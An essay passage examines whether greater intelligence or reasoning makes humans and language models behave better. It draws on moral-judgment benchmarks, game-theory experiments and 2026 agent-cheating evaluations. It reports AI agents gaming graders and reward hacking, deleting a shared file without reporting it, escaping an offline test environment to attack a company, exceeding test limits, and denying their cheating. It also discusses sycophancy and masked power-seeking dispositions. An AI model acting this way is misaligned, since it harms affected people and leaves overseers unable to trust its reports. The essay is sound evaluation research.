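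*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), an earlier draft of the survey results, sets out several possible effects of moral reflection. Reflection might improve behaviour, change nothing, supply excuses for what people already want to do, or lead people to moral truths that do not affect how they live. The results fit the last possibility fairly well, provided that the ethicists' stricter views are closer to the truth. The results also count against the idea that reflection makes people behave much better or much worse.

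Schwitzgebel and Rust chose behaviour they could count, so their studies could miss other differences, such as ethicists being kinder parents or braver under a dictatorship. Ethicists and other philosophers are also probably about equally intelligent, so comparing them tests the effect of practice in moral reasoning, not the effect of intelligence.

### Numbers and politics

Reasoning skill might also help people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013) with 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

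| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 223 of the 298 people who used the cream (about 75%) and in 107 of the 128 who did not (about 84%). The cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number, and most participants got the problem wrong. People who were better with numbers did better, as one would expect.

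Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on how a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime. In this version, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more about the data than those who were not.

Later attempts to reproduce this pattern had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. The mixed evidence doesn't justify claiming that reasoning skill makes people more partisan. But if the newer result is right, being good with numbers doesn't make people less biased either.

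### What the human evidence implies for AI

Nearly all people have an evolved capacity for sympathy, guilt and shame. Most grew up with adults who scolded them for hitting other children, and everyone depends on the goodwill of others. Studies of people therefore measure what intelligence adds to motives that are already broadly similar and fairly decent. They do not show that intelligence would produce such motives in a system that lacked them.

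Suppose that 90 out of 100 people want to help strangers and 10 want to exploit them, and that each does one unit of good or harm. The total is 90 − 10 = 80 units of good. If better reasoning doubles what each person achieves, the total rises to 160. Now suppose the split is reversed in a group of 100 machines. The same improvement in reasoning raises the total from 80 units of harm to 160. Better reasoning would be linked with better results among the people and worse results among the machines, though neither group's values changed.

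The findings from repeated games are the easiest to apply to AI, because they depend on little more than an agent having a goal and expecting to meet its partner again. They also fit Fox and Shulman's warning that a very powerful AI would have little incentive to cooperate, since the higher scorers' cooperative advantage largely disappeared when future rounds mattered less.

The Swedish results support the weaker conclusion that intelligence may help people who already care about others notice what others need and act on it. The same could be true of a language model that has absorbed fairly decent values from human writing. Other possible explanations apply only to people. For example, intelligent people may give more because they can easily earn the money back. The part of the link that runs through education depends on what teachers teach, because people and AI systems that learn quickly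 can learn bad lessons as easily as good ones.

The ethics professors' behavior shows that moral expertise doesn't guarantee moral conduct, but it doesn't show how large the gap between the two would be in an AI system. A philosopher who thinks eating meat is wrong may still crave it. A language model has no appetite for meat, but it may tend to please users, which could create a similar gap.

Even the twin comparison doesn't quite match the question a user has about a new chatbot. Elinder and Erixson compared men with different test scores, but didn't test whether raising one man's score would make him give more. The closest equivalent to the twins among AI systems would be two models whose training differed only in whatever made one more capable.

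## Comparing AI models of different capability

Nobody has found two commercial AI models that differ only in capability. Released models usually also differ in size, data, age, developer, and how much work went into their behaviour. Researchers outside the companies compare them anyway, because they cannot retrain them. The direction of their results depends on whether they study moral verdicts or behaviour, and on which year's models they test.

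### Driverless-car dilemmas

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people around the world whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. People made about 40 million choices. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, generated thousands of similar dilemmas and put them to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. (A model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning counts as two configurations.)

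The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, social status and fitness, whether they are humans or pets, and whether they are crossing the road legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it alone affects a group's chance of being saved. If a model saves a group 65% of the time when its members are young and 35% of the time when they are old, the effect of age is 0.30. Every model then has nine effects, which can be compared with the nine effects for people:

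D = √( (m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)² )

In this formula, m is the model's effects, h is the average human effects, and D is the distance between them. A model that is 0.3 below the human average on age, 0.4 above it on species and equal to it on the other seven factors has a distance of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Larger models were closer to people. The trend that fitted best was

D ∝ S^−0.10

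where S is the number of parameters and ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying S by 10 multiplies D by 10^−0.10, which is about 0.79, so ten times the parameters cuts the distance by about 21%. This is slow progress. To halve the distance, a developer would need about 2^10, or 1,024, times as many parameters.

The trend explains half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), which leaves plenty of room for a larger model to be further from people than a smaller one. Takemoto's figures allow a rough estimate of how often that happens. After allowing for differences between model families, the slope is 0.096 and the typical scatter around the trend is 0.095, both on a logarithmic scale. If the scatter follows a bell curve, then for two models in the same family, one of them k times as large as the other,

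P(larger model is closer to people) = Φ( 0.096 × log₁₀(k) / (0.095 × √2) )

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. With ten times the parameters, the larger model is closer about 76% of the time. With twice the parameters the figure is only about 59%, not much better than a coin toss.

Models that reasoned before answering were also closer to people, and the difference was largest among small models. Under the fitted equation, their distance from people is about 30% below that of other models at 1 billion parameters, 20% below at 10 billion and 9% below at 100 billion. The difference disappears at around 550 billion. Takemoto suggests that very large models may already have most of what the extra reasoning provides.

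A short distance doesn't mean that a model has good morals, because the people in the original experiment preferred, on average, to save high-status characters over low-status ones and fit characters over large ones. If the human effect of status is 0.3, a model that ignores status but matches people on everything else has a distance of 0.3. A second model that matches people on everything, including status, but gives age 0.2 less weight has a distance of 0.2. The second model scores better, though many people would think the first has better values. A developer who trained a model to treat everyone's life as equally important could easily make its score worse. Takemoto acknowledges that the participants were mostly from Western countries and that their average is not a universal moral standard.

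The trend may simply mean that larger models are better at reproducing patterns in human writing, including whom people would rather save, which is a kind of moral knowledge. The larger models' distances also varied less, which fits with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more similar preferences. All of this evidence comes from models choosing between two groups in a story, rather than from their actions.

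### Knowledge and behaviour in 2024

The number of parameters is a crude measure of capability, because a well-trained small model can beat a badly trained large one. Ren and colleagues measured capability more directly, using 12 tests that covered school mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and other subjects. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the set of weights that spreads the models out as much as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's capability score is

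capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ to z₁₂ are its rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, whose squares add up to 1. With only two positively correlated tests, both weights would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.41.

Compressing 12 results into one number loses surprisingly little. Among the 26 chat models in the main analysis, the score captured 70.8% of the variation, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. They turned every safety test round where necessary so that a higher result meant safer behaviour:

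| Test | What a high result means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

The 12 capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. ETHICS therefore tracked capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does, and a developer could raise a model's ETHICS score by making the model more capable in general. On the two behavioural tests, more capable models tended to do worse.

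The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker than it looks. With 26 models, a rough 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −50% runs from about −13% to −75%, and the real uncertainty is greater because some of the models are closely related. The correlation also uses only the order of the models, not the size of the differences between them. Ren and colleagues note that the results changed little from one model to another, so more capable models may have behaved worse by an amount too small to notice.

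Flattery is a stronger case. The correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) among base models, which have only learned to predict text, so training on people's preferences cannot be the whole explanation. Models that predict text better may also be better at guessing that someone who has stated an opinion will hear agreement. If so, better prediction directly produced more flattery.

BBQ, a test of social bias, measures ability and behaviour separately using very similar material. Its questions include which of two people is bad with technology. In one version the passage contains the answer, so the test mostly measures reading, and capability correlated with good results at +76.8%. The other version leaves the answer out, so the model should say that it can't tell. This tests whether the model fills the gap with a stereotype, and the correlation was −37.3%, which Ren and colleagues count as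 low.

Ren and colleagues are cautious about generalising from this. They warn that some tests of behaviour may track capability closely, and that researchers should measure which ones do rather than assume. The models they tested are also more than two years old and far weaker than current commercial models.

### Cheating by agents in 2026

Companies now use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and browsing the web. Researchers can therefore test a model's conduct by watching what it does when it has a chance to cheat. Cheating, which researchers usually call reward hacking, means getting credit for a task without properly doing it, for example by tampering with the program that grades the work, or reaching the goal in a way the user would not accept.

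In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The cheating test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

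| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

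GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models are among the strongest on the market, and they cheated much less than the models at the bottom. This is the opposite of the trend in the MACHIAVELLI games. But the developer also seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, while the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

The percentages are averages over the 25 scenarios, so they can hide large differences between scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would then see far more cheating than the average suggests. The estimates are also imprecise, with Faisal reporting a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences near the top of the table could therefore be due to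 chance, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large for that.

Models rank differently on different kinds of conduct. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to follow. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks, although they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, so it has some reason to keep them happy, but it pays for the public tests itself and keeps the test items secret to keep them out of training data.

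Other tests have found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 computer-security tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts checked individually. With ordinary instructions, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found rates of 0.3% and 3.4%.

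Instructions also had a large effect on how often models cheated. The strictest version, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and stricter wording made four models cheat more. The same model can therefore look honest or dishonest depending on how its instructions are worded, even though its capability is unchanged.

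The British government's AI Security Institute found something similar in July 2026, when it tested five leading models on computer-security tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

The same institute ran 43 tests in which it gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the tests, about 21%, the model went beyond the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models, so the result is not directly comparable with Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1%. It is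 still a reason not to treat the lower figure as typical of how Anthropic's models behave.

### Needing to cheat and being able to

Cheating rates have a further problem as a measure of values, because capability affects them even when values stay the same. A model that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. Take two models that each cheat on 40% of the tasks they cannot do honestly, and never on the rest. The weaker model cannot honestly do half of the tasks, while the stronger one cannot do 5% of them:

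weaker model: 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of tasks

stronger model: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of tasks

The stronger model cheats a tenth as often, though both models respond to an impossible task in the same way. It would cheat more often if the tasks were harder. The difficulty of the tasks for each model could therefore partly explain the low cheating rates at the top of Gray Swan's table. It could also partly explain why Kouremetis found so much cheating, since the models honestly solved only 26.1% of those tasks on average.

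Capability can also increase cheating, because some forms of cheating require skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke out of an environment that should have kept them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A chatbot from 2023 would have done none of this because it lacked the ability, even if it had been strongly motivated to score well.

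A fairer comparison would use tasks that no model can complete honestly but where every model can easily find a way to cheat. Differences in how often the models cheat would then reflect willingness more than skill, though they would not explain where that willingness came from.

### Successive versions from one developer

Comparing a model with its predecessor removes some of the differences between companies, and it is the comparison that matters to someone whose chatbot has just been updated. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. This looks like a clear improvement, though part of the drop may come from greater skill at the tasks.

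An update can also improve one kind of conduct while making another worse. Suppose a new version of a coding agent cheats less than the old one but more often fails to mention a problem that blocked its work, such as a missing file. A buyer who saw only the cheating rates might wrongly trust the new version to report problems too.

If this imaginary agent reports such obstacles when instructed to, its silence did not come from a lack of skill, and more skill might not fix it. That would resemble the gap between knowledge and behaviour that Ren and colleagues found.

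### Alignment work as a hidden cause

Developers tend to put more alignment work into their stronger models, partly because those models can do more damage. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Capability and alignment work therefore increase together, and comparing finished models mixes up their effects.

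A simple formula describes the mixture. Let b be the effect on conduct of one step up in capability when alignment work stays the same. Let c be the effect of one extra unit of alignment work, and let d be the number of extra units that usually come with each step in capability. If these effects simply add up, then across many models

observed change in conduct per step of capability = b + c × d

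In a hypothetical case, each step up in capability makes conduct 2 points worse (b = −2) and each unit of alignment work makes it 5 points better (c = 5). If developers add one unit of work with each step, conduct appears to improve by 3 points (−2 + 5 × 1 = 3). If they add only a fifth of a unit, it appears to get worse by 1 point (−2 + 5 × 0.2 = −1). In both cases, the capability step itself makes conduct 2 points worse.

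This might be why more capable models did worse on conduct in 2024 and better in 2026. Developers may have started to spend much more on the behaviour of their best models. But the models also changed, and so did the tests, from text adventures to realistic office and programming work, so the two results do not determine b. The correlation between capability and good conduct can have the opposite sign to the effect of capability on values.

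Takemoto controlled for model family and release date to try to isolate the effect of size. The link with size remained, and release date added nothing. But release date is a poor proxy for alignment work, since two models released on the same day may have had very different amounts. About 95% of the models dated from 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to appear. Takemoto also put OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in a mixed group called "Other" and had to rely on estimates of their size. Takemoto favoured chat versions over base models, so most of the models compared had already been through post-training.

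Alignment work may also improve test scores more than it improves behaviour. Ajeya Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A capable model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Either problem could make the strongest models look better behaved than they are.

Companies' decisions about what to release can further distort comparisons. Suppose there are 100 models, with 25 in each of four groups: strong and well behaved, strong and badly behaved, weak and well behaved, and weak and badly behaved. Capability and conduct are unrelated in this set. If companies release everything except the weak, badly behaved models, which nobody would buy, then all of the weak models the public can test behave well, but only half of the strong ones do. An outside researcher would find that more capable models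 behave worse, even though capability has no effect on conduct. If companies instead held back the strong, badly behaved models for fear of the harm they might do, the researcher would find that more capable models behave better.

Base models avoid part of this problem because they have had no post-training, which makes the finding about flattery in base models unusually informative. But the models in that comparison still learned from different text. Researchers who can train models themselves can make a better comparison by starting with one model and changing a single part of its training.

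### When limited capability keeps a model safe

Some of the reasons people feel reassured by current models have little to do with the models' values. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Other claims concern the models' values and the company's monitoring.

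METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards were good enough. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review, but METR says the company removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

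METR used similar reasoning a year earlier. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its low-risk verdict partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4, which is much weaker than today's models.

Someone who trusts a model for this reason should trust it less when its capability rises, unless there is separate evidence about its values. In rough terms,

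P(serious harm) = P(bad values) × P(serious harm | bad values)

if only a model with bad values would do such harm. Take a model with a 5% chance of bad values and, if it has them, a 1% chance of being able to do serious harm and doing it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a more capable version raises the second figure to 20%, the risk goes up to 1%, even though its values are no more likely to be bad. To bring the risk back to 0.05%, the chance of bad values would have to fall from 5% to 0.25%.

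So a developer has to make a model's values much more reliable just to keep the risk the same. Anthropic raised its own rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports (ai.rud.is, 2026, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). The second report also lists as one limitation of its argument that a model's capabilities and tendencies might both change suddenly as models get larger.

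## Giving the same model more time to reason

Changing how much one model reasons before it answers is a more direct test than comparing finished models. If better reasoning led to better values, extra reasoning should change the model's answers for the better more often than for the worse. Such experiments have produced changes in both directions.

### Sharing points or keeping them

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had language models play a version of the common-fund game that Rand and colleagues used with people, usually called a public goods game. Each of the four players starts with 100 points and either contributes them all or keeps them, and the experimenters again double the fund and share it equally. If k of the other three players contribute, a player earns

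contributing: 50 × (k + 1)

keeping: 100 + 50 × k

so keeping the points always earns 50 more. But if all four contribute they earn 200 each, and if nobody does they have only 100 each.

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered immediately. Li and Shirado then made it write out a set number of reasoning steps before answering. Five or six steps cut its contributions by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. These results resemble the disputed claim by Rand and colleagues that people are instinctively generous but become selfish when they reflect.

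Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, running each game 100 times. They included a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game with 100 points to divide. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it:

| Pair | Contributed in public goods game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96%, 20% | 95%, 16% | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100%, 2% | 96%, 3% | 47, 30 |
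| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 99%, 93% | 100%, 96% | 41, 32 |

In the first three pairs, the developer had given the second model extra training in reasoning, so that training, rather than the reasoning, could have caused the drop in cooperation. The Claude pair is one model with a setting switched on or off. That makes it more comparable with the experiment on GPT-4o's reasoning steps, but reasoning lowered cooperation by 63 points in GPT-4o and by only 6 in Claude.

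Claude's small drop suggests that time to think does not by itself make a model keep its points, and that training affects what the model concludes when it reasons. Li and Shirado think that post-training with human feedback teaches models to give cooperative answers, while techniques for reasoning come partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. That might explain o1's behavior, but not why GPT-4o, which was not designed as a reasoning model, also became less cooperative when it wrote out its steps. We also can't tell from these figures what Anthropic did differently. Claude still became less generous in the dictator game, where its average gift fell by 9 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

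Keeping the points also turned out badly for the models that did it. In a ten-round version, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. When the two models played together, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. The more intelligent students in the repeated games described earlier learned to cooperate because it earned them more, but o1 mostly did not. However, o1 had less information, because it was told only that future interactions were uncertain.

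### Whether keeping the points shows worse values

Contributing costs a player 50 points and gives 50 to each of the other three. A player who gives each other person's points a weight w, compared with 1 for their own, should contribute if

3 × 50 × w > 50

that is, if w is more than 1/3. On this reckoning, a model that keeps its points cares less than a third as much about each of the others as about itself.

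But the points are worth nothing to a language model, and the instructions don't give it a goal, so it has to guess one. One of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning began by clarifying the objective and ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", although nobody had told it to maximise its own score. It may have treated the game as an economics exercise. If so, a choice to keep the points wouldn't show that it would be selfish in other situations.

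DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the common fund, but its other results do not look like simple greed. It gave away 28 points on average in the dictator game, where a purely selfish player would give nothing. It also gave up points in all 100 trials to punish a player who had taken points from someone else.

Still, an agent that assumes it should act in its own interest whenever its instructions don't specify otherwise could do real damage, for example by using up computing time that several teams share. So the results are some evidence about how the model would behave, even if it has nothing that should be called greed.

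Cooperation can be misleading too. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on a "harmony game" in which each player chooses green or blue. A player who chooses green earns 8 points if the other player chooses green and 7 if the other chooses blue. A player who chooses blue earns 7 or 3 points in the same cases. Choosing green earns more for both players whatever the other one does, so both selfish and generous players should choose it. GPT-4o and two other older models chose green only about 60% of the time. Newer reasoning models chose it every time, and all but once when their reasoning was set to the minimum.

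Some of GPT-4o's apparent generosity may therefore have occurred because it didn't understand the payoffs. If so, a model that contributes less once it understands them has not necessarily acquired worse values, since it may be making an informed choice for the first time.

### Newer models and longer games

Later studies do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. de Melo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against partners that followed fixed strategies. The models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, about the same as Claude 3.5 and more than GPT-4o. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones.

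The last round is more revealing about values because the partner can't retaliate afterward. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of every game, while GPT-5.2 never did. Both models understood the harmony game perfectly, so they are unlikely to have differed because one misunderstood the basic payoffs. They seem to have had different dispositions toward betraying a partner who can't retaliate, at least in a game played for points.

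These newer models differ from the older ones in much more than reasoning, as de Melo and colleagues point out. A closer comparison comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and 38 games. On ten games that measure cooperation, most of them played for ten rounds, reasoning made little difference:

| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
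|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Reasoning improved all three pairs' scores on games that test how many moves ahead a player thinks, but it didn't make the models clearly more or less cooperative. The DeepSeek pair moved toward more cooperation, the opposite of Li and Shirado's result, perhaps because repeated games give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer's identity predicted it better than reasoning ability did. But the pairs are all cheaper or older models, so the strongest models might respond differently to a change in reasoning.

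*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of seven identical agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game and could pay to reward or punish one another. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 13.7. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of a single model, o3-mini, from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6.

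Higher reasoning effort made the o3-mini agents contribute more to the group, but it did not make them uniformly kinder. At the high setting, about two thirds of contributions were at least 15 tokens, while about 30% were 5 or fewer, up from 7% at the low setting. The agents also punished one another more, relative to how often they gave rewards, and their average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0.

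### Moral answers under pressure

A good reasoner should change its answer when it hears a good correction and keep it when someone misleads it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested this in nine models, from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. They asked questions with two options, then repeated each question with a note saying, without any argument, that experts or most people favoured one option. A helpful note favoured the option marked correct in the benchmark's answer key, and a misleading note favoured the other.

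For each model they calculated

ratio = share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful note / share of right answers abandoned after a misleading note

A ratio above 1 means that the model follows good advice more readily than bad. On factual questions the average ratio was 1.58, and it rose with the model's ability. GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.3. On moral questions the average was 1.04, and more capable models did no better. Taken at face value, this means more capable models are better at recognising good advice about facts, but not about morality.

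But the models' moral answers were no better than chance even before anyone applied pressure. On average they matched the benchmark 50.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, and the smallest model scored highest, at 53.4%. These results are suspicious because the questions came from ETHICS, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on that test were strongly correlated with capability.

Kim and Flanigan rewrote the ETHICS questions as "binary verification tasks", with options A and B each correct half the time, but their appendix gives few details of how they turned each moral scenario into two options. One of their checks suggests that something went wrong. The paper's counts imply that at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer on 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions. On those questions, the models matched the benchmark only 51% of the time, compared with 78% on factual questions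 with the same level of agreement.

Models that agree with one another about everyday morality should not be wrong half the time. Perhaps the rewriting matched some questions with the wrong answers. Or perhaps the models all defaulted to the same option, such as A, on questions they could not answer, which would also produce a score of 50%. Either way, the benchmark was a poor measure of how well the models could tell right from wrong.

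This undermines the moral ratio, because its numerator and denominator both measure how often a model gives up its first answer when a note contradicts that answer. A model might do so 37% of the time, whatever the question. If the benchmark's answer key is unrelated to the model's judgement, it labels 500 of 1,000 answers "wrong" and 500 "right" roughly at random. The model gives up about 185 of each, so the ratio is about 1. A model with excellent moral judgement would get the same result if the answer key were scrambled. The study therefore does not establish that models cannot tell good moral advice from bad.

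Its finding about reasoning is more reliable, because a model can be too easily swayed whether or not the benchmark's answers are right. When Kim and Flanigan asked models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the share of "right" moral answers that models abandoned rose from 37.1% to 50.7%, and the share of "wrong" ones they corrected rose from 36.8% to 51.0%. The instructions told the models to ignore irrelevant social noise. But about two thirds of the average rise in abandoned "right" answers comes from the smallest model, whose rate rose from 11.5% to 90.7%, and the rate fell in three models.

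GPT-4o is a more useful case. When experts supposedly favoured the other option, it abandoned about 10% of its "right" moral answers without reasoning, 32% with brief reasoning, and 56% when it could reason at length. The pattern was similar on factual questions, where the benchmark is more reliable. With brief reasoning, the average share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 31.8% to 47.4%, and the ratio fell from 1.58 to 1.18. In about a third of the factual failures that the researchers examined, the model reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning but then gave the wrong answer.

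### Reasoning after harmful training

Reasoning mostly seems to have made things worse in the experiments on GPT-4o, but an experiment from October 2026 found a large improvement. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) further trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all across different versions of the model.

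Kaplan then tested the versions on something unrelated to medicine. The questions offered a model more resources, access or independence than its task needed, and the good answer was to decline. The table shows how much the share of good answers changed, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct medical advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
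|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The version trained on 75% harmful answers was almost indistinguishable from the one trained on none when reasoning was on, but 30 points worse when it was off. It also gave harmful medical advice on 2% of new questions with reasoning and 42% without it.

One reading is that reasoning corrects the bad disposition. A few sentences of reasoning were enough to remove much of the difference. In a separate run, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was 20.9 points worse than the clean version when neither reasoned, but only 4.7 points worse after 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which seemed to remove some of the difference but much less than real reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning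 matters. The model also did not appear to be plotting, since selfish reasoning led to a well-behaved answer in only 6 of 349 replies.

The other reading is that reasoning hides a disposition that remains in place. Measurements of the model's internal activity support this. The version trained on 75% harmful answers had moved 71% of the way from the version trained on correct advice to the one trained entirely on harmful advice, measured along a direction associated with seeking power. The bad behaviour also returned when someone switched the reasoning off, which companies often do to save time and money.

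The two readings are compatible. Reasoning improved what the model did without undoing what it had learned, much as someone with a bad temper may behave well after counting to ten. For a user whose chatbot always reasons, the better answers are a real benefit. For someone testing the model's values, they can be a problem. Good answers came about 96.6% of the time from the clean version and 95.4% from the version with 75% harmful training when both reasoned, and 87.8% and 57.4% of the time when they did not. If answers are independent, ten good ones in a row give a likelihood ratio in favour of the clean version of

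reasoning on: (0.966 / 0.954)^10 ≈ 1.1

reasoning off: (0.878 / 0.574)^10 ≈ 70

so the tester learns almost nothing with reasoning on and a great deal with it off.

It is less clear why reasoning led to better answers. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may then have brought back habits from the developer's earlier training, which happened to be better than the new ones. If the earlier training had been harmful and the new examples good, the same process might have made the model worse. Kaplan did not test this. One way would be to take a model that reasons selfishly, train it on considerate answers without any reasoning, and see whether more reasoning brings the selfishness back.

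The experiment was also limited to one small reasoning model and to questions that looked like tests. An earlier study of a larger Qwen model, trained entirely on harmful advice, found bad answers even with reasoning on. That agrees with Kaplan's results for the highest shares of harmful training, but it doesn't show how well reasoning would protect a larger model at lower shares.

### When second thoughts are improvements

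Whether a change of mind is likely to be an improvement depends partly on how good the first answers were. Let a be the share of first answers that were good, f the chance that reconsidering fixes a bad answer, and s the chance that it spoils a good one. Then

share of changes that are improvements = (1 − a) × f / ((1 − a) × f + a × s)

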